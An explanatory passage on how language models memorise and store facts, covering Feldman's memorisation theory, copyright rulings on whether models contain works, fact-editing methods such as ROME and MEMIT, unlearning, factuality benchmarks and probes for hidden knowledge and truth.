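Repetition helps to explain why models memorise famous books. The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that the most accurate models may also have to memorise examples they have seen only once. His argument concerns classifiers, which assign labels to inputs. A model memorises the label y of a training example x to the degree

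P(training with the example gives y for x) − P(training without it gives y for x)

If the model gives the right label with probability 1 after training with the example and 0.1 after training without it, the example scores 0.9. An example that the model would have labeled correctly without training on it scores close to zero.

Suppose the bank trains a classifier on a million past borrowers. Half of all borrowers belong to common types, and the other half belong to 500,000 rare types, such as beekeepers with seasonal income, each accounting for one borrower in a million. The chance that a rare type appears exactly once in the data is about 37 per cent, so about 184,000 types appear once. Together they account for 18 per cent of future borrowers. If the model ignored the single examples and could only guess whether these borrowers will repay, it would misjudge about half of them, or 9 per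 cent of all future borrowers. A model that had memorised the examples could use them to make better predictions.

The model can't memorise only the useful examples. The records may also include a borrower so unusual that nobody similar will ever apply, or one whose outcome somebody entered wrongly. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorisation, explains that such examples look just like the useful ones during training. Training a model to the lowest possible error therefore makes it memorise both.

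This argument assumes that rare types make up a substantial share of future cases and that one member of a type is a good guide to the others. It also assumes that common types reveal little about rare ones, since otherwise a general rule about income and debts would make the single examples unnecessary. Labels must also be mostly correct. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that memorising can reduce accuracy when many labels are wrong, and says it is unclear how far the theory extends to typical datasets.

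*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) tested Feldman's theory on three language tasks, estimating each example's influence instead of retraining the model without it. The most memorised examples tended to be atypical, and removing them lowered accuracy on new texts more than removing the same number at random. This supports Feldman's claim that memorised examples can be useful, but not the stronger claim that no other way of learning would do as well. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorisation also helps by letting a model combine rare features from separate examples.

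Feldman's argument doesn't explain the copy of *Harry Potter*. To classify a rare case correctly, a model needs its label and enough detail to recognise similar cases, but not its exact wording. Models also reproduce popular books best, and these probably appear many times in the training text through copies and quotations.

### A tiny average and a complete book

A model can store a whole book even if its capacity is only about 0.002 bits per training token, as in the earlier calculation for a model with 8 billion parameters. The first Harry Potter book has about 80,000 words, or roughly 107,000 tokens. If a model that knows English well needs another 3 bits per token to reproduce the book exactly, the book takes up about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters can hold about 252 billion bits, nearly 800,000 times as much.

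If the training text contained the equivalent of 1,000 copies of the book, or 107 million tokens, those 320,000 bits would come to only 0.003 bits per training token. That is close to the average for the 8-billion-parameter model, even though the model would contain the whole book.

### Whether a model contains a copy in law

In November 2025, courts in Munich and London gave opposite answers on whether a model contains the works it was trained on. The Munich case concerned the lyrics of nine German songs. GEMA, which manages the rights of composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI over GPT-4 and GPT-4o. According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, both sides agreed that OpenAI had used the lyrics in training. In response to simple requests for a song's lyrics, ChatGPT reproduced large parts of them almost exactly.

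The court concluded that the lyrics were in the model's parameters, and it didn't require GEMA to show where. Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* reports that the court treated even storage as probability values as a "reproduction in any form". The court also rejected OpenAI's defence under the EU's exception for text and data mining, which covers temporary analysis but not lasting copies in a model.

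OpenAI has appealed. According to Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026), it argues that its models learn statistical relationships and don't store copies that anyone can simply retrieve. This distinction is weak for a memorised text, because statistical relationships specific enough to reproduce a text are a way of storing it. If a model continues a passage exactly with a probability of 40 per cent, as with passage B, the code length of the continuation is only 1.3 bits. The rest of the information comes from the prompt and the parameters. If the prompt gives only a song's title, most of the information about the lyrics must come from the parameters.

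In London, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains that Getty dropped its claim about copying during training because the evidence indicated that the training took place outside the UK. Getty also dropped its claim about the model's outputs after Stability agreed to block the prompts in question. The main remaining copyright question was whether the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the UK.

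The UK High Court held that a model can be an infringing copy only if it has at some time consisted of, contained or stored a copy of a work, according to Mondaq's *U.K. High Court Issues First Major Ruling On Generative AI And IP*. Getty argued that the parameters of Stability AI's model were a transformed version of its photographs. Stability replied that nobody could reconstruct the photographs from them, BananaIP's *Images Copyright and AI Getty Vs. Stable Diffusion* reports. The judge agreed with Stability and found that the model doesn't "store or reproduce any Copyright Works (and has never done so)", according to Castanet's *Stability AI largely wins UK court battle against Getty Images*. Getty received permission to appeal, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that it was to put its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026.

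The rulings differ partly because the courts applied different legal tests and had different evidence. The Munich court could compare ChatGPT's outputs with the lyrics, while Getty had withdrawn its claim about outputs. The models and works also differed. A model can memorise a short, popular song and still be unable to reproduce most of the millions of photographs in a picture library. Both courts could therefore be right about the works before them, although without testing the works it is hard to establish that Stable Diffusion stores no copyright works at all.

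The same Munich chamber ruled against the music generator Suno in July 2026. DATEV's *Urteil GEMA gegen SUNO* reports that GEMA entered the original lyrics, the title and a musical style, but nothing about melody, harmony or rhythm. If the melody came out recognisably the same, it probably came from the model. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also loses some detail but still counts as a copy.

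A court can also hold a company liable for its model's output without deciding what the parameters contain. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable for Gemini answers that infringe copyright.

Cooper and colleagues argue that US law could treat a model as a copy of the particular books it has memorised, but not of everything in its training data. This would make it hard for all authors to sue together, because their evidence would differ. An author whose book was memorised as thoroughly as *Harry Potter* could show that Llama 3.1 70B contains nearly all of it, but on the same test Kadrey could show only that the model contains less than 1 per cent of *Sandman Slim*.

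## Where does a network keep a fact, and can the fact be changed?

The Munich court decided that GPT-4's parameters contain song lyrics without requiring GEMA to show where. Researchers have tried to locate much smaller pieces of information, such as the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle. The answer "Seattle" is a single word that anyone can check, so a method that can explain a loan decision should also be able to explain how a network produces this answer.

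### Neurons as keys and values

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, call a neuron's incoming parameters its key, and the list of outgoing parameters that it adds to the token's list, scaled by its activation, its value. The neurons in one layer, known together as a feed-forward layer, then resemble a table with one row per neuron. For a token with the list x, the layer adds

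Σ_i f(x · k_i) v_i

where k_i and v_i are the key and value of neuron i, and f replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose that a key responds to landmarks in Seattle and its value raises the score for "Seattle" by 0.4. If x · k_i is 3, the row raises that score by 1.2. If x · k_i is negative, the row adds nothing.

To test this view, Geva and colleagues picked 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each key, graduate students read the 25 pieces of training text that activated it most and looked for patterns. They found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. The patterns in the early layers were mostly about wording, such as text ending in "substitutes", while more of those in later layers were about a subject, such as television programmes.

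The values were harder to read. The researchers turned each value into a ranking of possible next tokens, then checked whether the top token was the one that came next in the text that most activated the corresponding key. This almost never happened in the first ten layers, and the share rose to only 3.5 per cent in the later ones. Chance would give 0.0004 per cent, so some values do match the continuation of their key's pattern, but most don't contain an answer this method can read.

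### From the Space Needle to Seattle

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a form of activation patching called causal tracing to look for where a model recalls a fact. They run the model normally and save its activations. They then run it again with random noise added to the lists of numbers that represent the subject's tokens, which obscures the subject. Finally, they repeat the noisy run but restore one saved activation, and measure how far the probability of the right answer recovers.

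*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) shows such a trace for the Space Needle in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 in the normal run and 0.001 in the noisy one. An activation that raised it to 0.5 would restore a little over half of the lost probability.

Meng and colleagues averaged their results across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the list of numbers at the subject's last token, after layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring what the neurons had added recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. When they held the neurons at their noisy values, restoring the lists in the lowest layers no longer helped, so the recovery from those layers had depended on neurons in later layers.

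In their proposed account, the model gathers the whole name "Space Needle" at its last token. Neurons in the middle layers then respond to the name and add information about the Space Needle, including its city. In later layers, attention copies this information to the end of the prompt, where it raises the score for "Seattle".

### Rewriting a fact with ROME

If this account is right, changing the parameters at that point should change the fact. Meng and colleagues developed a method for doing this, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes the table W of outgoing parameters in one middle layer. ROME treats the activations of all the layer's neurons at the subject's last token as a single key k, and what the layer adds, Wk, as the value. The method doesn't involve finding a neuron that holds the fact.

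To move the Space Needle to Paris, the researchers average the activations for "Space Needle" over 50 random opening texts, which gives the key k\*. They then search for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" while hardly changing how it continues "Space Needle is a". The new table is

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Multiplying W′ by k\* gives exactly v\*. The table C records which directions are common among the keys in a sample of Wikipedia text, and dividing by it reduces the change along those directions. Without C, a key at right angles to k\* would be unaffected, but a key of the same length 60 degrees away would receive half of the change. Editing a fact about the Space Needle can therefore alter the model's output for other subjects.

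The researchers tested ROME on 7,500 false statements, counting an edit as successful if the new answer became more probable than the true one. Edits succeeded in 100 per cent of cases with the original wording and 96.4 per cent with paraphrases. For similar subjects that should have kept the old answer, the true answer remained more probable in 75.4 per cent of cases, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing. Ordinary further training of one layer also succeeded in every case with the original wording, but the true answer remained more probable for similar subjects in only 40.4 per cent of cases.

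An edited model can also make up further false details. After the researchers changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. Edits also work in only one direction, so changing where the model places the Space Needle doesn't change its answer when someone asks for Seattle's famous landmark.

### The best place to edit isn't where the trace points

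ROME's success seemed to confirm that causal tracing had found where the model stores facts, though Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues checked 652 individual facts that GPT-J knew. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing a layer should work best for facts traced to that layer.

Edits were not more successful where the trace was stronger. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, the correlation between the trace and the success of the edit was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the trace raised this to 94.8 per cent.

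ROME's average success was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, which may have left little for the trace to predict. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. On average, the layer then accounted for only 58.5 per cent of the variation in success. Much of the variation remained to be explained, but adding the trace never accounted for more than a further 3.2 percentage points.

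They suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so. Each layer adds to the same list of numbers, so an edit in layer 6 can outweigh what layer 17 adds about Seattle without removing it. If so, causal tracing correctly shows where the information is during a run, while editing shows where an engineer can override it.

This weakens a common way of confirming explanations, which is to change the component an explanation names and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the component can control the answer. To show that the component normally produces the answer, a researcher also needs to know whether the same change would have worked elsewhere in the network. For example, an engineer who makes the bank's model approve a customer by editing layer 6 hasn't shown that layer 6 caused the refusal.

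### Edits in realistic use

Most early tests of editing gave the model a lot of help. They often used teacher forcing, which *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes as feeding the model the correct answer and checking its prediction at each token. If the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the model gets "Wilhelm" wrong, the test still supplies "Wilhelm" before the model predicts "Conrad". The tests also ignored any output beyond the length of the correct answer.

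Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, removed this help. They edited models to correct wrong answers, then asked the questions with ordinary instructions, let the models write until they stopped on their own, and had another language model judge the answers. Across three models, average success fell from about 96 per cent in the usual test to 39 per cent in this one. Many edited models gave the new answer but then repeated it endlessly or contradicted it.

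The results for Llama 3 8B show how much the methods differ. MEMIT is a successor to ROME that spreads each change over several layers, while GRACE and WISE store edits in parts added to the model:

| Method | One edit, usual test | One edit, realistic test | After 1,000 edits, realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | 100% | 56.0% | 22.9% |
| ROME | 98.7% | 69.1% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 64.9% | 0.0% |
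| GRACE | 99.9% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| WISE | 91.0% | 12.1% | 7.2% |

The last column shows the results when the researchers made the edits one after another. Further training did best, but it destroyed nearly all of the model's answers to unrelated questions. GRACE left those answers intact but hardly changed the ones it was meant to change. MEMIT did better when it made all 1,000 edits at once, though no method exceeded 30 per cent however the edits were grouped. In a smaller experiment with five groups of 20 edits, later groups undid earlier ones and were less successful.

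Newer methods have the same difficulty. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) presents an editor whose overall score on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 67.3 per cent after 20 successive edits to 59.2 per cent after 40. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, suggest a reason. A model's activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If they typically vary by 100 in one direction and by 0.01 in another, an edit that adds 0.1 to both changes the first by a thousandth of its usual variation and the second by ten times. Ren and colleagues don't assume that the model uses the low-variation directions for anything important, so this alone doesn't prove that an edit does harm. In their experiments, though, editing parameters consistently damaged the models' core abilities.

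An edit should also change whatever follows from the fact. If the Space Needle is in Paris, it is in France, and a visitor needs euros. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested such consequences in models that fill in masked tokens. Even after a successful edit, the models LLaDA and Dream scored only 33 and 50 per cent on the fact's logical consequences. Teaching the change differently may help. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) found that models reasoned much better with new information when they learned it from background stories than from isolated facts.

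In practice, it may be best not to edit the parameters. Ren and colleagues found that retrieving the updated information and adding it to the prompt worked better than every parameter-editing method in all the conditions they tested.

### Separating memorised text by curvature

Editing one fact at a time requires knowing which fact to change. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) instead looked for a property that distinguishes memorised content in general. They used the curvature of the training loss, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the parameters move away from their trained values in a given direction.

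For a single memorised passage, the curvature is high in some directions because a small change to the parameters along them makes the model lose the exact wording. But different passages depend on different directions, so averaging over many texts makes these directions look flat compared with those used for general skills. For example, suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for one text out of 1,000 and zero for the others, while a second direction has a curvature of 1 for all of them. The average curvature is 0.1 in the first direction and 1 in the second.

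Measuring the curvature exactly is impractical for a large model, so the researchers estimate it. They split each table of parameters W into components,

W = Σ_ij C_ij u_i v_jᵀ

where v_j is a pattern in the activations that enter the table, u_i is a pattern in how the loss responds to what comes out, and C_ij is the size of the component. If μ_j and λ_i measure the strength of these patterns over about 20 million tokens of text, the estimated curvature is λ_i × μ_j. The researchers keep the most curved components until they account for 60 per cent of the total curvature, and delete the rest.

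They did this in three of the 32 layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model. Before the edit, the model could complete almost all of a set of memorised passages exactly. Afterwards it completed 3.4 per cent of them, and 16.1 per cent of a separate set of historical quotations. Another method, trained on a list of passages to forget, did nearly as well on similar passages but left 60 per cent of the quotations intact. The curvature method also made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, by about 0.26 bits per token.

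Its effect on other abilities varied widely:

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Accuracy fell most for rare facts. It dropped by 78 per cent for naming companies' chief executives but hardly changed for common facts, such as a country's largest city. In one word problem, the model wrote the same reasoning as before but added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260.

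This doesn't mean that a third of the model's mathematics was memorised. Merullo and colleagues point out that the deleted components could include a precise mechanism for calculation that few texts require. The comparison between answering from a supplied text and answering from memory is easier to interpret, because the questions are similar and only the source of the fact differs. It suggests that the model can lose stored facts and still reason with facts it is given.

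An image classifier provided a clearer test, because the researchers had given a tenth of its training images random labels and so knew exactly what it had memorised. Before the edit, it gave the memorised label for 81.6 per cent of these images. Afterwards, it gave the memorised label for 3.5 per cent and the correct label for 66.5 per cent. It had evidently learned enough general patterns to classify most of these images, but the memorised labels had overridden those patterns.

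### What remains after unlearning

Unlearning methods are meant to remove chosen information from a trained model, such as a private address or a copyrighted text. Researchers usually test them by checking whether the model still outputs the information. But a model can stop outputting information that it still contains, just as an edit can override a fact that other layers still supply.

Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have fully removed any memory. They expect that memorised text would probably resurface after further training or other changes to the model, as earlier work has found with unlearning. Their own tests support this. When they altered positions in the prompts, the average length of text that the edited model reproduced exactly rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens, compared with a rise from 4.6 to 9.8 for the rival method. The rival method also tended to make the model write nonsense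 when it encountered a memorised passage, so the model must still recognise at least some of those passages.

*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that the simple form of ROME's change can help identify which layer somebody edited, and that the altered parameters can indicate which relation the edit concerned. Someone inspecting the model might thus learn, for example, that its owner had changed the model's output about a person's place of work, even if the owner wanted to hide the edit.

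### Why there is no readable table of facts

The rows don't correspond to facts, so researchers can't print them and read what a model knows, even though the comparison with keys and values suggests they could. In the model that Geva and colleagues studied, a typical text activated between 10 and 50 per cent of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and the layer's output was the sum of their rows. In at least 68 per cent of cases, the top token of that sum wasn't the top token of any single row.

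ROME avoids this problem by treating a layer's neurons together, but it lets researchers look up only the facts they already thought to ask about, not list all the facts stored there. The table W returns a value for every possible key, even one that stands for nothing, so researchers can't tell from W which keys belong to real subjects. They can get the key for the Space Needle only by running the model on its name. The resulting value may carry the tower's city, height and age, so reading one of these facts requires running the remaining layers with a question.

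Better units might help, but nobody has found units that match individual facts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) notes that networks don't naturally divide into neurons, attention heads or layers. Sparse autoencoders may not help much, since *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds the two almost equally easy to interpret. Even a correct label for a unit, such as "landmarks in Seattle", wouldn't show which landmarks the model knows.

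Researchers who want to measure a model's knowledge therefore still ask it questions. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* uses 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, without examining the parameters.

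## How much of what a model retains is true, and can it be recalled?

A model's parameters may contain facts that it fails to state when asked. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of the band Oasis, which played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may correctly complete a sentence stating this fact in an article about the band, but give a wrong answer when asked, "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" It may then pick Oasis from a list of four bands. Researchers therefore need separate tests for whether a model has encoded a fact, whether it can state it, and whether it can tell it from a falsehood. Counting the bits in the model's parameters can't replace any of these tests, because false statements take up bits too.

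### Training on false statements

Training rewards a model for predicting its training text, whether or not the text is true. Suppose a museum opened in 1923, but nine out of ten training sentences that give its opening year say 1925 and the rest say 1923. A model that gives 1925 a probability of 0.9 and 1923 a probability of 0.1 needs an average of 0.47 bits to encode the year. A model that gives 1923 a probability of 0.99 and 1925 a probability of 0.01 needs about 6 bits, so training favours the model that repeats the error.

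Experiments confirm that networks readily store falsehoods. Allen-Zhu and Li's models answered questions about invented people, and Zhang and colleagues' image classifiers learned random labels, about nine in ten of which must have been wrong.

True statements are easier for a model to learn than false ones when they fit a general pattern, because the model can predict them from the pattern without storing each one separately. But a museum's opening year doesn't follow from any pattern, so if many texts repeat the wrong year, the model has little information to correct it.

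Researchers can also be wrong about what is true. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* took many of its answers from Wikidata, which listed 2015 as the founding year of Makran Medical College, while Wikipedia lists 2017. When its author, Bojie Li, corrected several such answers, the questions moved from the hardest level to an easier one, because he had marked models' correct answers as wrong.

### Right, wrong and withheld answers

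Factual benchmarks consist of short questions that the model must answer without searching the web. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA, which has 4,326 questions. The best models of the time answered fewer than half correctly. Some of its reference answers were wrong, so Google researchers published a corrected set of 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified* (2025). *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes another Google benchmark, which uses only questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia, so the answers were probably in the model's training data.

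The company Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark that also penalises wrong answers. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and an answer that the model withholds counts as zero. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 was right on 68 per cent of questions and had a net score of 46, so it was wrong on about 22 per cent. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54. The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't right, which was 11 per cent for this model. If c is its percentage of right answers, then

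c − 0.11 × (100 − c) = 54

which gives a c of about 59. The table shows the same calculation for older models, using launch results from *AA-Omniscience* (2025) and a later edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*:

| Model | Edition | Right | Wrong | Withheld or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | 59% | 5% | 37% |
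| GPT-5.5 | earlier | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| GPT-5 | launch, 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% |
| Grok 4 | launch, 2025 | 39% | 39% | 22% |

In an edition before October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* gave GPT-6 Astra a net score of 44, the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. Astra wasn't among the three most accurate models, the third of which scored 65 per cent for accuracy, so it answered between 44 and 65 per cent of the questions correctly and at most 21 per cent wrongly. Rounding affects these figures slightly. The October 2026 edition dropped questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't directly comparable with earlier ones.

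A low hallucination rate isn't evidence of knowledge, because a model that can answer few questions can still achieve one by declining nearly all the others. The lowest rate in that edition, 1 per cent, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters.

When a model declines to answer a question, it is hard to tell whether it has stored the answer. According to *SimpleQA Verified*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82 per cent of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64 per cent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2 per cent. In August 2026, Epoch AI began telling models that they were playing a guessing game with no penalty for errors. Across the models it retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15 per cent to under 1 per cent. Some of the added answers will be lucky guesses, so neither way of asking gives an exact count of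 what a model knows.

These percentages are also scores on deliberately hard questions, not shares of all facts. SimpleQA consists of questions that GPT-4 found difficult, and Google later filtered some of them against newer models. A model may also have been trained on the questions, as Epoch AI suspects of Qwen3-Max-Instruct. This seems to be a minor problem on AA-Omniscience, because the 86 models tested scored almost the same on published questions as on secret ones.

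### Recall and model size

Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* measures how factual recall grows with size. He tested 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters and fitted the line

A = α log10 N + β

where A is the share of questions a model answers correctly and N is its number of parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added about 15.9 percentage points, so doubling the size adds about 4.8. In mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted recall better than the number in use for each token. This is what one would expect if facts are spread across all the experts.

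Capacity can be proportional to the number of parameters while recall grows only with its logarithm, because a larger model has to add increasingly obscure facts. Suppose there are 1,000 famous facts, 10,000 less famous ones, 100,000 obscure ones and so on, and a test has 100 questions from each group. Each tenfold increase in capacity then lets a model learn roughly one more group, which adds 100 right answers.

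The straight line is partly a result of how Li built the test. He sorted questions into seven levels according to which of six reference models, from 0.5 billion parameters up to a leading commercial model, could answer them. All levels count equally, so a model's score has to rise as it passes each reference size. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) provides better evidence. It found the same kind of relationship in a separate test of 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, where size accounted for 79 per cent of the variation in recall. Llama models did better than their size predicted, and Gemma and Qwen models did worse, so training matters too.

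Li also used his line to estimate undisclosed model sizes, including 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. An independent check, *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, found that about 9 per cent of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and that the code scored models differently from the paper's description. Corrections reduced the GPT-5.5 estimate to about 1.5 trillion, which the critics don't trust either. Li replied that he had produced the paper and code with an AI agent in about four days and had known it was too early to publish. His revised version removes 89 questions and gives a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

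Li also found that newer open models don't recall a larger number of obscure facts than older ones of the same size, although they do much better on reasoning tests. This result held in every variation the critics tried. Better training methods can apparently teach a model to reason with fewer parameters, but they don't reduce the number it needs to store an arbitrary date.

Whether a model can state a fact depends on how widely the subject is covered and what kind of fact it is, as well as on the model's size. Li compared entities by how many language editions of Wikipedia cover them. For the most widely covered entities, models gave the right name in 73 per cent of cases but the right year in only 47 per cent. For the most obscure, they did so in 30 and 26 per cent. A famous bridge appears in thousands of texts, but few of them give its opening date. Models also guess more readily when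 many answers seem plausible. They gave wrong answers to between 37 and 47 per cent of questions about years, but to fewer than 1 per cent of questions about capitals.

### Facts that are stored but not recalled

A wrong answer doesn't show whether the fact is missing from the model's parameters. Calderon and colleagues investigated this with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had encoded a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the point where the answer appears, about 100 words on average, and had it finish the sentence or answer a question. To test whether the model knew the fact, they asked four questions without the article, two in the same direction as the article and two reversed. For example, if a direct question named a band and asked for a club, the reversed question named the club and asked for the band. They collected eight responses to each question and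 counted the question as passed if more than half of the gradable responses were right.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts tested. But they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them when they answered without writing out any reasoning, and still failed to recall 11 to 12 per cent when they did write it out. In Google's smaller Gemma 3 models, the share of facts neither encoded nor recalled fell from 85 per cent at 1 billion parameters to 23 per cent at 27 billion.

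The size of the gap between encoding and recall depends on how each is defined. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tasks, but as known only if it passes all four questions. If a model passed each task and question 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it would encode 99 per cent of the facts (1 − 0.1²) but know only 66 per cent (0.9⁴), even though no question was harder than any other. Results for the same fact are unlikely to be independent, so the real effect is probably smaller. Requiring the model to pass all four questions also magnifies differences between popular and rare facts. With pass rates of 96 per cent for popular facts and 89 per cent for rare ones, the model would know 85 and 63 per cent of them, close to what Calderon and colleagues found for the popular and rare facts that Gemini 3 Pro had encoded.

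Other results are better evidence that the models had encoded the facts. GPT-5 recalled fewer facts when the question was reversed (74 per cent, compared with 83), but in a multiple-choice test, models recognised the right answers to reversed questions at least about as often as to the original ones. Written reasoning also helped mainly with encoded facts. In models trained to reason, it recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the encoded facts that they couldn't recall directly, but only 5 to 20 per cent of the facts they hadn't encoded. The questions needed no chain of deductions, so Calderon and colleagues think the reasoning helps a model recall the fact, much as a person may remember a name by thinking about related things.

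Reasoning helps more on some tests than on others. Across 30 pairs of models in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, it added 2.3 percentage points on average and lowered the score in some pairs, partly because the models declined more questions when reasoning. It didn't help with the most obscure facts. The best models answered only about 22 to 28 per cent of questions about these correctly, so the near-complete encoding that Calderon and colleagues report may not extend beyond fairly prominent facts from Wikipedia.

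### Hidden knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for facts inside the model instead of changing the question. They define knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones:

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

Each answer can be scored from the model's outputs, such as the probability it gives that answer, or from its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if a score based on activations gives a higher K than any score based on outputs.

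In one example, Gemma 2 9B was tested on which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. The candidates included two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, making eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, "Volvo" 0.012, and "Volvo Buses" close to zero. "Volvo" still ranked above three of the wrong answers, so the right answer ranked higher in three of the eight pairs and K was 3/8. When the researchers showed the model each answer and measured how likely it was to label the answer true, K rose to 5/8. A probe on the activations ranked both right answers above all the wrong ones, for a K of 1.

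The researchers repeated this for about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they generated 1,000 answers from each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and added the right answer if it hadn't come up. They trained the probe on other questions. On average, K was 40 per cent higher in relative terms (for example, 0.70 rather than 0.50) with the probe than with the best score based on outputs. The increase was 57 per cent for Gemma and only 14 per cent for Llama 3 8B.

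For 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Generating more answers therefore won't recover all of this knowledge. Choosing the generated answer that the probe ranked highest raised accuracy from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent. Accuracy would have reached 32.0 per cent if the generated answers had always included the right one.

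The comparison may overstate the gap, because Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on labelled answers but did not train the three output scores they tried. The definition requires the probe to beat every possible output score, and a better one might match it. The researchers also tested only small models. Even a perfect ranking would show only that the activations contain enough information to choose between the candidate answers, not that the model could name the answer without a list.

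### The search for a truth direction

If a model's activations distinguished true statements from false ones on every subject, researchers could use them to check its answers. A simple way to look for such a direction is to subtract the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns and colleagues searched without labels. They paired each statement with its negation and trained a probe to minimise

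[p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

averaged over many pairs. Here p(x⁺) and p(x⁻) are the probe's outputs for the statement and its negation. The first term makes the two add up to one, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The other term stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything.

Properties other than truth can also meet these conditions. "Most people believe this" nearly does, since people who believe a statement usually reject its negation. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann made this kind of objection in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). They also tested the method of Burns and colleagues and a probe trained on labelled statements, and found that both failed to generalise in basic ways, for example to negated statements. A probe that had learned only that "Paris" goes with "capital of France" would be right about most plain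 statements but would also accept "Paris is not the capital of France".

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) proposed an explanation for the failure on negations in *Truth Is Universal*. In their account, the activations for a statement are roughly

h = m + τg + τpn

where τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. The list m is an average, g is a general truth direction, and n is a direction whose meaning flips under negation. A probe trained only on plain statements finds g + n. For negated statements, true and false ones differ along g − n, and the probe's reading of that difference is proportional to

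(g + n) · (g − n) = ‖g‖² − ‖n‖²

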